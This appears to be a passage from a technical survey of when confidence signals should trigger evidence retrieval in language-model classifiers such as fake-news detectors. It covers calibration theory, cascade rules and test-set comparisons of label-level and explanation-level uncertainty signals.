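A confidence trigger would search for evidence about the private photograph first, although that search doesn't help on average. It would be better to search for evidence about the flood, even though the model is more likely to be right about the flood than about the photograph.

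Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on the first classifier's true chance of being correct is optimal if that chance ranks inputs in the same order as the gain. They describe three situations where the orders differ and test each with image classifiers.

A confidence threshold can work poorly when the second classifier is good at only part of the task. In their experiment, the first network had learned all the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, while the second had trained on all the dog images but only 2% or 4% of the others. The threshold sent the second network difficult pictures of every kind, including many that it was bad at classifying. When the second network had trained on all the images, the threshold worked about as well as a rule that also used the second network's confidence. A retrieval store can likewise be useful for only some inputs. ExDR's store of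 3,532 past posts may help with a recycled disaster photograph but contain nothing relevant to a new kind of deception.

Another is noise in the labels. The researchers gave random training labels to up to 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another image collection. Neither network could then do better than chance on those classes, but the first network's low confidence kept sending their images to the second. The equivalent in fact-checking is a post whose correct label is disputed. The model's low confidence is appropriate there, but more evidence may not settle the label.

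The last is a change in the data between training and use. Here some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and a rule that used only the first network's confidence did not account for this.

In all three situations, a learned rule did better. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the gain from the first classifier's probabilities, for example as +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 for no change. Training the network requires labeled examples on which both classifiers have run. It also overfitted badly in one version of the dog experiment, despite having hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. If the first classifier's probabilities carry no information about where the second one fails, the learned rule reduces to an ordinary confidence threshold.

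In question answering, confidence weakly predicts how much retrieval will help. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) compared verbalized confidence with the benefit of retrieval on 8,837 question-model pairs. Uncertainty correlated with benefit at 0.154, while confidence correlated with the quality of the final answer at 0.276 to 0.309. Retrieval improved 35.4% of the answers, and uncertainty predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.628.

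Some methods therefore try to predict the gain from retrieval. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026), one predictor is a small language model that reads the question and the top passages. Another compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. Both need the search results, so they can't avoid a search, but they could help decide whether to use the results.

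*Stop or Clarify?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2027) estimates the gain from a search before running it. Its fact-checking system, SEAC, looks up similar past cases and checks how much another search improved the evidence and reduced the doubt. It adds this estimate to the current risk of error, subtracts the cost, and searches if the total is high enough. Adding the risk is hard to justify. In Howard's theory, the risk matters only through its effect on the gain. Under SEAC's rule, a claim with a risk of 0.8 and an estimated gain of 0 gets a higher score than one with a risk of 0.3 and a gain of 0.3, even though searching is expected to help only with the second.

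### What a trigger adds to random selection

The fair comparison for a trigger is a budget-matched control, which retrieves equally often but picks its inputs at random. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong and colleagues derive an exact formula for the difference. Let D be the effect of retrieval on one input: +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the trigger selects the input and 0 if it doesn't. Writing E for the average over all inputs,

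accuracy with the trigger = accuracy without retrieval + E[S × D]

The control selects the same share of inputs, E[S], but its choice has nothing to do with D, so on average

accuracy with the control = accuracy without retrieval + E[S] × E[D]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves E[S × D] − E[S] × E[D], which is the covariance between being selected and gaining from retrieval. The base error rate of the selected inputs does not appear in it. A trigger beats random selection exactly when the inputs it selects gain more from retrieval than the average input.

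Suppose a model labels 1,000 inputs and a trigger selects the 400 with the lowest confidence. If the system retrieved for all of them, the results would be:

| Group | Inputs | Wrong at first | Rescues | Harms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 400 | 240 | 110 | 15 | 95 |
| High confidence | 600 | 150 | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| All | 1,000 | 390 | 140 | 60 | 80 |

The possible policies then compare as follows:

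| Policy | Retrievals | Extra correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0 | 0 | 61.0% |
| Random 400 | 400 | 32 on average | 64.2% |
| Always retrieve | 1,000 | 80 | 69.0% |
| Trigger | 400 | 95 | 70.5% |
| Perfect trigger | 140 | 140 | 75.0% |

The random policy gains 32 labels, 40% of the 80 that always retrieving would gain. The trigger gains 95, or 63 more, which matches the formula: 0.095 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.063.

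The trigger does well here because the model is wrong more often on low-confidence inputs (60%, against 25% on the others) and retrieval corrects a larger share of those errors (46% against 20%). If retrieval had corrected few of them, the trigger could have done worse than random selection, as in the earlier example of 100 posts.

### The most that a perfect trigger can add

If there is no limit on retrieval, the trigger also has to beat the better of two policies, always retrieving and never retrieving. Dong and colleagues prove that even a perfect trigger's advantage over the better policy equals the smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate.

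A perfect trigger retrieves whenever retrieval would correct a wrong answer (a rescue) and never when it would make a correct answer wrong (a harm). Its accuracy therefore exceeds that of never retrieving by the rescue rate, and that of always retrieving by the harm rate. Always retrieving is the better of these two simple policies when rescues are more common than harms, and never retrieving is better when harms are more common, so the perfect trigger's lead over the better policy is the smaller of the two rates.

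In the example, the rescue rate is 0.14 and the harm rate is 0.06, so a perfect trigger would get 60 more labels right than always retrieving. The confidence trigger gets 15 more right, a quarter of that gain. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the rates given earlier imply that a perfect trigger would gain 13.2 points over always retrieving with Wikipedia passages, but only 3.7 with the small pools, where retrieval rarely does harm.

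Accuracy with and without retrieval is not enough to determine how much a trigger could gain. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on AMG fell by 8 points with retrieval, so the harm rate must have been 8 points above the rescue rate. If retrieval rescued no cases and harmed 8%, a trigger could add nothing to a policy of never retrieving. If it rescued 20% and harmed 28%, a trigger could add up to 20 points.

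The result doesn't apply when the system can't retrieve for every input. With a limit of 400 retrievals in the example, the best simple policy is to pick 400 inputs at random. The confidence trigger beats this policy by 63 labels, slightly more than the 60 that a perfect trigger could add without a limit. The limit leaves more room for improvement because, even if retrieval never did any harm, a good trigger would beat random selection by using the 400 retrievals on inputs that need them.

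### When calibration matters

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't affect a trigger with a tuned threshold. It replaces each score *s* with f(s), where f is strictly increasing, so *s* is below a threshold *t* exactly when f(s) is below f(t). The same inputs therefore trigger retrieval when the threshold is changed to f(t).

Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from a cost. With a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule keeps every label with a score above 0.8. The overconfident signal in the first section gave 0.95 to all its wrong labels, so the rule would keep them all, although a tuned threshold of 0.97 separates them perfectly from the correct ones. Calibration also helps a designer use one threshold on several datasets without retuning it.

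Even a perfectly calibrated chance of error isn't enough to calculate the threshold. In the example of 1,000 inputs, retrieval repairs 36% of errors and spoils 10% of correct labels. If retrieval is free, the formula (s + c) / (r + s) gives a threshold of about 0.215. Suppose the model correctly assigns a 0.25 chance of error to every input in the high-confidence group. The rule then retrieves for all 600 inputs and leaves 15 fewer labels correct, because errors in this group are harder to repair than average. Tuning the threshold on final accuracy would have revealed the loss.

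Recalibration can also change the order, for instance if it adjusts each label separately. This may be an improvement. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. ExDR uses the same threshold for both labels. If a model's "real" answers are right less often than its "fake" answers at the same score, two thresholds could work better.

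### Why label probabilities might be calibrated at all

None of this explains why a language model's probabilities should match its chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that ordinary next-token training should produce this match, even for probabilities assigned to the meaning of a whole answer.

Their argument is about base models, which have only learned to predict text. Training penalizes such a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to one that is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696. If it gave 0.6 instead, the penalty would be 0.673. Correcting miscalibration therefore reduces the penalty, so a well-trained model shouldn't have miscalibration that is easy to correct.

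An answer can have many wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The researchers group replies by meaning and define semantic confidence as the total probability of the most likely group. PCC similarly adds up the probabilities of the words for True and of the words for False, but semantic confidence covers whole replies.

The argument has three steps, with different levels of support:

- The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over these groups exactly when a certain kind of adjustment can't reduce its average penalty. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording in the top group by a factor that depends only on the current confidence, and then rescales everything to sum to one. To turn 0.7 into 0.6, the factor is 0.643.
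- They assume that training leaves no easily learned adjustment unused. Earlier work proves only weaker versions of this.
- They ask when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely it must already change the probabilities of its first token. They prove that this takes only a small extra calculation if the model can tell, at each point in the reply, how likely it is to end up with its top answer. This shows that a simple adjustment exists, not that training will find it.

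Together, these steps predict that a base model will be calibrated if, before it starts writing, it can estimate which answers it is likely to give, even if it can't identify the correct one.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, can make the model's confidence exceed its accuracy. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one of two possible answers is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty even though the answer is wrong 40% of the time.

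Step-by-step reasoning can break it for a different reason. On a hard math problem, the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the steps, so it can't adjust its first tokens accordingly.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four datasets of math and factual questions. For each question they drew 50 replies, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often it was correct. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did as well as large ones. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident.

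A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps isolate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both trained with a next-token penalty, and both were better calibrated than a third version that was trained further with direct preference optimization. This method teaches the model to favor some replies over others and drops the next-token penalty.

Step-by-step reasoning also had the predicted effect on math questions, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the most common sampled answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. A system that retrieved evidence whenever agreement among its samples was low would therefore do so for many questions it had already answered correctly.

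The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons for five sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated when this distribution was easy to predict, but not when it was hard. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and reply style, all on GSM8K. Most of the hard cases also involved step-by-step reasoning, so something else about such reasoning could be responsible.

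A system that writes the label first easily meets the condition about knowing the answer in advance. Other conditions are more doubtful, since many deployed models have gone through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on labeled posts uses a suitable penalty, but training has to stop in time. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the penalty on new data has begun to rise, which makes the classifier overconfident. A fake-news classifier trained on a few thousand posts could easily become overconfident in the same way.

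The theory also applies only to questions similar to the training text. The researchers don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people often write. The same may be true of fake news, because many people repeat its claims.

If the model writes its explanation before the label, the label's probability in a single run isn't the semantic confidence that the theory describes. Suppose 70% of a model's possible explanations lead to "fake" and 30% to "real", and the model gives the matching label a probability of 0.98 after each explanation. Its semantic confidence in "fake" is about 0.69, but any single run shows a label probability of 0.98, so the uncertainty would be visible only across repeated runs.

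The experiments measured calibration error, not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Reinforcement learning could push every probability toward 1 while keeping the answers in the same order of confidence. This would ruin calibration but leave the decisions of a trigger with a tuned threshold unchanged. If it also scrambled the order, the trigger would get worse, and order-preserving recalibration couldn't fix it.

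## Test-set measurements of label-level signals

A direct way to check a label-level signal is to run the model on a labeled test set and see whether the signal is lower on the inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers usually do this without retrieval, so the result concerns only *e*, the chance that the first label is wrong. It doesn't measure *r*, the chance that evidence would correct a wrong label, or *s*, the chance that evidence would change a right label to a wrong one.

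Searching for evidence can't resolve some low-confidence classifications, such as whether a film review is "positive" or "very positive". Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, expect the uncertainty on their test sets to be of this kind because the tasks don't depend on recalling facts.

### Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four datasets

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several signals on Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both some way behind the newest models. Two of their datasets consist of sentences from film reviews: SST-2 has 872 to label as positive or negative, and SST-5 has 2,210 to sort into five grades. The others are 6,000 questions from Yahoo! Answers with ten possible topics, and 8,604 pairs of an Amazon search and a product with four degrees of relevance. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B, with cost relative to a reply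 that contains only the label:

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, top-2 version | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Mean of four verbalized figures | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Probability-weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Label-token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Sampling agreement, four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
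| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

Every signal ranks correct labels above wrong ones more often than chance, but even the best does so in only about 69% of pairs. Only four of the signals could be computed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the service used to access it did not return token probabilities. These four ranked in the same order as before, from 0.710 for the top-2 version down to 0.579 for sampling agreement.

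When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the AUROC of its label-token probability fell to 0.529, barely above chance, while that of sampling agreement rose to 0.622. This fits the earlier point that when the explanation comes first, the model's uncertainty can be seen only by comparing repeated runs.

### Few distinct values leave few thresholds

On SST-2, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, from 0.6 to 0.98, and more than half of its answers were exactly 0.95. This leaves few thresholds for a designer who wants at least 98% accuracy on the reviews the system keeps. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the reviews and leaves 97.9% accuracy. The next rejects 39.7% and leaves 98.7%, so closing the 0.1-point gap to the target means rejecting about 140 more reviews.

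Weighting the digits by their probabilities gives at least 630 distinct values on each dataset. Using these values, Merdjanovska and colleagues reached 98% by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews. AUROC improved only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit is the finer choice of threshold.

Tied scores also distort comparisons between signals. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the remaining inputs as the system rejects more of the least confident ones. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarises it in one number, but computing the area requires a way to fill in the curve between thresholds.

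Suppose a model labels 100 inputs four times each. All four runs agree on 80 inputs, and 60 of those labels are right. Of the other 20 labels, 10 are right. The curve then has three points: 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, 75% with 20 inputs rejected, and, by convention, 100% with everything rejected. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines and gives an area of 0.845. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold and gives 0.74. Almost all the difference comes from the line between 75% and 100%, which implies that the system can pick out the errors among 80 inputs that all have the same score.

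The choice reversed the ranking for Qwen3-32B:

| Signal | Linear AUARC | Rank | Stepwise AUARC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Top-2 version | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Mean of four verbalized figures | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Label-token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepwise method. It slightly understates the performance of a system that can choose at random among tied inputs. In the example, rejecting 10 of the 20 uncertain inputs at random would raise expected accuracy to about 72%. But expected accuracy would stay at 75% with random choices among the other 80, so sampling agreement's first-place ranking isn't justified.

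In a retrieval system, rejected inputs trigger a search. Moving the threshold on SST-2 from just below 0.95 to just above it would therefore send more than half of all reviews to the search engine. If a designer's budget covers searches for 30% of inputs, no threshold produces that rate. Counting a signal's distinct values before tuning a threshold on it is useful, especially if the model's provider hides the token probabilities that would separate the ties.

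### Comparing every label, including in tasks with many classes

Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probability of the label the model wrote. Cook and Song computed a probability for every permitted label and rescaled the results to sum to one. They tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets: SST-5, 20 Newsgroups (forum posts on 20 topics), Banking77 and CLINC150 (customer requests with 77 and 151 possible intents), and FEVER (fact-checking with three possible verdicts). For FEVER, they gave the model the evidence along with the claim.

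With many classes, labels often share their opening tokens. Suppose the model gives "card" a probability of 0.9 and then splits evenly between "card_arrived" and "card_declined". The first token has a high probability, but neither label has a probability above 0.45. The scoring program therefore has to follow each label along a tree of tokens and multiply the probabilities. Cook and Song found that scoring only the tokens where labels diverge worked about as well as scoring them all, with 96% fewer steps on Banking77. Replacing the labels with single letters took even less computation and kept the AUROC similar, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

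Averaged over nine of the models, most of these rescaled label probabilities had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.77. Verbalized confidence reached at most 0.66, and agreement over ten samples reached 0.57. P(True), which asks the model whether its label is correct and uses the probability of "True", scored 0.74. Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, also tested a true/false question and found it the best of five ways to score labels for moral attitudes in politicians' tweets. However, they judged the methods by the accuracy of the resulting labels and did not test whether low scores marked errors.

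The two studies disagree about the same model:

| Signal on Qwen3-32B | Merdjanovska and colleagues | Cook and Song |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.623 | 0.772 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.661 | 0.703 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.573 | 0.581 |

The studies disagree mostly about label probability. Comparing all the labels could explain this, but the studies also used different prompts and shared only one dataset. Averaging over the tokens of long labels is a less likely cause, because Cook and Song got 0.772 with that averaging too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement can change whether token probabilities or verbalized confidence looks better, even for identical answers. When two labels take nearly all the probability, rescaling barely changes the order of inputs, so a fake-news system may gain less from it.

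If a model mislabels 28 of 100 inputs and the trigger flags the 20 with the lowest scores, a signal with an AUROC of 0.62 finds about 8 of the errors and one with an AUROC of 0.77 finds about 12, compared with 5.6 for a random choice. Even the better signal misses more than half of the errors. These estimates assume that the scores for right and wrong labels follow normal distributions with the same spread.

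### When the next token is not the answer

All of these probability scores rely on the model writing a label next. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that the model may instead begin with other text, as in "I believe the answer is A", or that its first token may match a label by accident, as in "A possible answer could be C".

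*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that almost always produces the first kind of failure. The prompt quotes a reading question that ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with five numbers to choose from. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter. The five numbers typically had a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, yet after rescaling they looked like an ordinary distribution. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.615.

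One suggested check is to add up the options' probabilities before rescaling, which requires no labelled data. A total below one half is a warning, although the score may still be useful. For example, a widely used software library computes P(True) at a position where "True" and "False" have almost no probability. The raw probability of "True" ranked answers no better than chance on exam questions and worse than chance on trivia. Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 0.660 on exam questions and 0.860 on trivia.

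ExDR's label-level score would work poorly here, because it falls when both label words become improbable, even if the odds between them stay the same. ExDR's reply format reduces this risk somewhat, because the model has already written "The pair is" before the label. PCC's prompt for internal certainty has no such opening and tells the model to think step by step. If the model starts by writing out its reasoning, both label totals could be close to zero, and the claim would look highly uncertain.

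Forcing a model to choose a permitted label can turn a correct free answer into a wrong one, and how often this happens depends on the model. Cook and Song found that it happened on 11.6% of Banking77 requests with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but on at most 0.05% of the inputs in any dataset with Gemma 4 31B.

### Pooling the probability of synonyms

Rescaling over the exact label words discards the probability of their synonyms. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.40 for "fake", 0.05 for "real", 0.35 for "genuine" and 0.20 for "authentic". Comparing only the two label words gives "fake" a confidence of 0.89. Pooling the synonyms gives Real a total of 0.60, which changes the predicted label from Fake to Real.

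*The Silent Vote* (2026) identifies this loss as a main source of overconfidence when models classify without examples. Its method finds tokens close in meaning to each label and adds their probabilities to the label's own. The paper reports better calibration, but notes that pooling could add noise in models that represent synonyms poorly. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses a fixed list of equivalent tokens for each class, mainly to catch differences in spacing and capitalization. Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration result gives a theoretical reason to pool, since it applies to meanings rather than individual words.

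This is evidence for the idea behind token support, but not for its formula. In the example, "fake" is the most probable word and would be ExDR's label. Only one of the four candidates supports it, so token support is correctly low, at 0.25. But token support ignores how probable each candidate is, so it can be just as low when the model is almost certain. Pooling avoids this problem and keeps the useful part of the signal.

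### Label probabilities after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune classifiers, with varying effects on confidence. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) states that models frequently overfit during fine-tuning and become overconfident even when wrong. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes the smallest of its six training sets as the most prone to this. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that training models to follow instructions also made calibration significantly worse.

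More training data doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points after training on 5% of the data and by 6.6 points after training on all of it.

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration, particularly if the original model was poor at the task. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, trained two models to recognise customers' intents and then measured ECE on a separate set of 231 varied decisions:

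| Model | Banking77 accuracy | ECE on other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.0% → 76.7% | 0.057 → 0.134 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.2% → 64.0% | 0.278 → 0.204 |

The larger model started well calibrated but lost much of that calibration on unfamiliar tasks, while the smaller one started poorly calibrated and improved. Adding reasoning problems and long texts to the larger model's training data limited the rise in its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.013. On images of pets, *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) reports that ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.029 after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

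A fine-tuned model can be highly confident and still well calibrated. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with training all the weights of RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training all the weights gave an average confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018, while LoRA gave an average confidence of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.149. Calibration was worst on the sentence pairs that human annotators disagreed about.

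These studies measure calibration, not how well a fine-tuned model's confidence separates its errors from its correct predictions. Anyone adding a retrieval trigger to a fine-tuned classifier would need to measure the AUROC again and retune any threshold chosen before fine-tuning.

### Recalibrating scores and combining labellers

A few labelled examples can correct much of the miscalibration. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gave models labelled examples in the prompt, then trained a small network to adjust each model's confidence according to how confident and how accurate it was on those examples. With randomly chosen examples, average ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.072 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.122 to 0.045 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a task with many intents, Phi-4-mini's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.049.

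A simpler method, temperature scaling, raises all label probabilities to the same power and rescales them. With two labels, a single temperature never changes the order of inputs, so it can't affect a trigger with a tuned threshold. The order can change when there are three or more labels. For example, if one input has label probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 and another has 0.51, 0.49 and 0, taking square roots and rescaling lowers the top probabilities to 0.48 and 0.50, which reverses the order.

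*Label with Confidence* (Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan, 2024), a paper from Amazon, calibrated a fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 12 yes/no product-classification tasks. Its score is the highest value among all tokens that match a label, rather than their sum, as in pooling. Calibrating with 100 labelled examples from the same task reduced a measure similar to ECE from 0.070 to 0.038. Using only ten examples made it worse, and examples from other tasks barely helped on average.

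They then used the scores in a cascade. The system asks the cheapest model first and consults up to two more expensive models if the confidence scores suggest that this will help. Performance is in F1, which combines the share of "yes" labels that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found:

| Policy | F1 relative to Llama2-7B alone | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade, original scores | 1.016 | 1.9 |
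| Cascade, calibrated scores | 1.058 | 3.2 |
| Weighted vote of all three, calibrated scores | 1.046 | 7 |

This measurement is closer to a retrieval trial than the others, because low confidence leads to further work and the researchers check the final labels. But the further work is a second opinion from another model, which may fail on different inputs than a search would. The calibrated cascade also consulted the expensive models more often than the uncalibrated one, so some of its advantage may come from that extra use. The best calibration method adjusted "yes" and "no" separately, which can change how inputs are ranked by confidence, so better ranking may also have contributed. The table gives each policy's best result among several settings, so the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than a new user would see.

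## Test-set measurements of explanation-level signals

An explanation has far more tokens to measure than a label. Most studies of explanation-level signals use either prompts that put the explanation before the label or reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. ExDR writes a short explanation after the label, so the results of these studies only partly apply to it.

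### Token probabilities of the explanation

Becker and Soatto's *Cycles of Thought* (2024) has the closest test of sentence-level confidence. They gave GPT-3.5 questions from TruthfulQA, each paired with a right or wrong answer, and had it justify the answer. They averaged the log-probabilities of the explanation's tokens, which gives the logarithm of sentence-level confidence. Explanations of right answers had a slightly higher average, but the distributions for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart.

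As in ExDR, the model explained a fixed answer, but here the researchers supplied the answer, so the model sometimes had to justify one it would never have given. That should have made the wrong answers easier to spot, which makes the overlap more discouraging.

*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity, the inverse of sentence-level confidence, over whole responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including both reasoning and conclusion. The AUROC averaged 0.50 across four datasets, which is chance level. It was 0.469 on HotpotQA and 0.535 on MuSiQue, both of which require combining several facts, 0.598 on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, and 0.405 on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

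### Reasoning entropy and length on questions about images

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy uses the whole distribution over possible tokens, while sentence-level confidence uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06.

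*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared the average entropy of the answer, the average entropy of the reasoning before it, and the number of tokens in that reasoning. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reads images and reasons before answering. It answered 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, which ask whether an object appears in a photograph, and 951 from HallusionBench, which are about illusions, edited images and charts.

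These are the AUROCs for separating wrong yes-answers from right ones. The last column is a calculation from the published figures:

| Signal | POPE | HallusionBench | Pooled | Pairs from the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.492 | 0.662 | 0.432 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning entropy | 0.647 | 0.764 | 0.786 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning length | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.776 | 0.71 |

Each pooled figure lies outside the range of the two benchmark figures it combines, so pooling changes the result. The published rates imply 401 right and 34 wrong yes-answers on POPE, and 296 right and 129 wrong on HallusionBench. About 54% of the pooled pairs therefore compare answers from different benchmarks, mostly a wrong HallusionBench answer with a right POPE one. Even when the answer is right, HallusionBench chains average 176 tokens, against 60 for POPE, so these pairs partly measure which benchmark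 a question came from.

The last column excludes those pairs. Reasoning entropy and length still do better than answer entropy, but by less than in the pooled figures. Answer entropy's score rises from 0.432 to 0.62, so the pooled score is not good evidence that confident answers are more often wrong.

Singal looks only at yes-answers because the model is more confident when it answers yes than when it answers no, whether or not it is right. When false positives (wrong yes-answers) are compared with all other answers on POPE, answer entropy has an AUROC of 0.392, largely because the other answers include so many no-answers. Comparing wrong yes-answers only with correct ones removes the effect of this difference in confidence.

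The restriction leaves out wrong no-answers, which make up about half of the errors on POPE, and questions to which the model gave no clear answer (22.1% on POPE and 12.6% on HallusionBench). Across all clear answers, both yes and no, the AUROCs for detecting errors on POPE were 0.554 for answer entropy, 0.636 for reasoning entropy and 0.686 for length. On HallusionBench they were 0.602, 0.768 and 0.630.

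According to Singal, the restriction is only a diagnostic tool, because nobody knows the true labels when a system is in use. But the system can pick out the yes-answers using only the model's own answer, so a trigger could use one threshold for yes and another for no.

Results on the same questions also show that reasoning can make a label-level signal useless. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a related model that answers without reasoning, had an answer-entropy AUROC of 0.899 on POPE, compared with 0.492 for the thinking model. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning raises answer-token probabilities in models that read images, and attributed this to commitment to the reasoning already written. The effect depends on training, though. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a model from another developer, still had an AUROC of 0.716 for answer entropy and 0.759 for reasoning entropy.

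Refusing questions with unclear answers or the longest reasoning raised the thinking model's accuracy on POPE from 71.0% to 93.8%, with 62.7% of the questions left. Refusing only those with unclear answers gave most of the gain, raising accuracy to 91.1%. The Instruct model reached 96.7% on 63.0% of the questions using answer entropy, so not reasoning worked better for this task.

These signals miss some errors. In 11 of the 34 false positives on POPE and 14 of the 129 on HallusionBench, the reasoning chain was short and confident, with entropy below the median for correct yes-answers.

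### What remains once length is known

Reasoning entropy and length were correlated at 0.70 on POPE and 0.44 on HallusionBench, so entropy may partly reflect length. Singal did not test whether entropy adds information beyond length. Mallappa (2026) ran this test in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* for a related score from DeepConf, a method for discarding weak chains of reasoning.

At each position, DeepConf takes the 20 most probable tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities. The result is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 then have very low probabilities. DeepConf averages these values over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest window average as the chain's score.

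Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 500 math problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a chain's score from the logarithm of its length, then ranked chains by how far their scores were above or below the line. For example, a chain that scores 13 when chains of its length typically score 12 gets +1.

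| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did as well as the confidence score or better, and the score fell to chance without it.

Much of the dependence on length comes from taking a minimum. Token confidence drifts slowly, so it has more time to reach a low point in a longer chain. When Mallappa extended the measured part of the same MATH500 chains from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74. After shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

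Sentence-level confidence is a mean, so it avoids this effect. Among correct MATH500 chains, mean token confidence had a rank correlation with length of only −0.08, compared with −0.50 for the lowest window. On GSM8K, however, the mean's correlation was also −0.50. Mallappa reports that the mean, too, carried no information on either set once the effect of length was removed.

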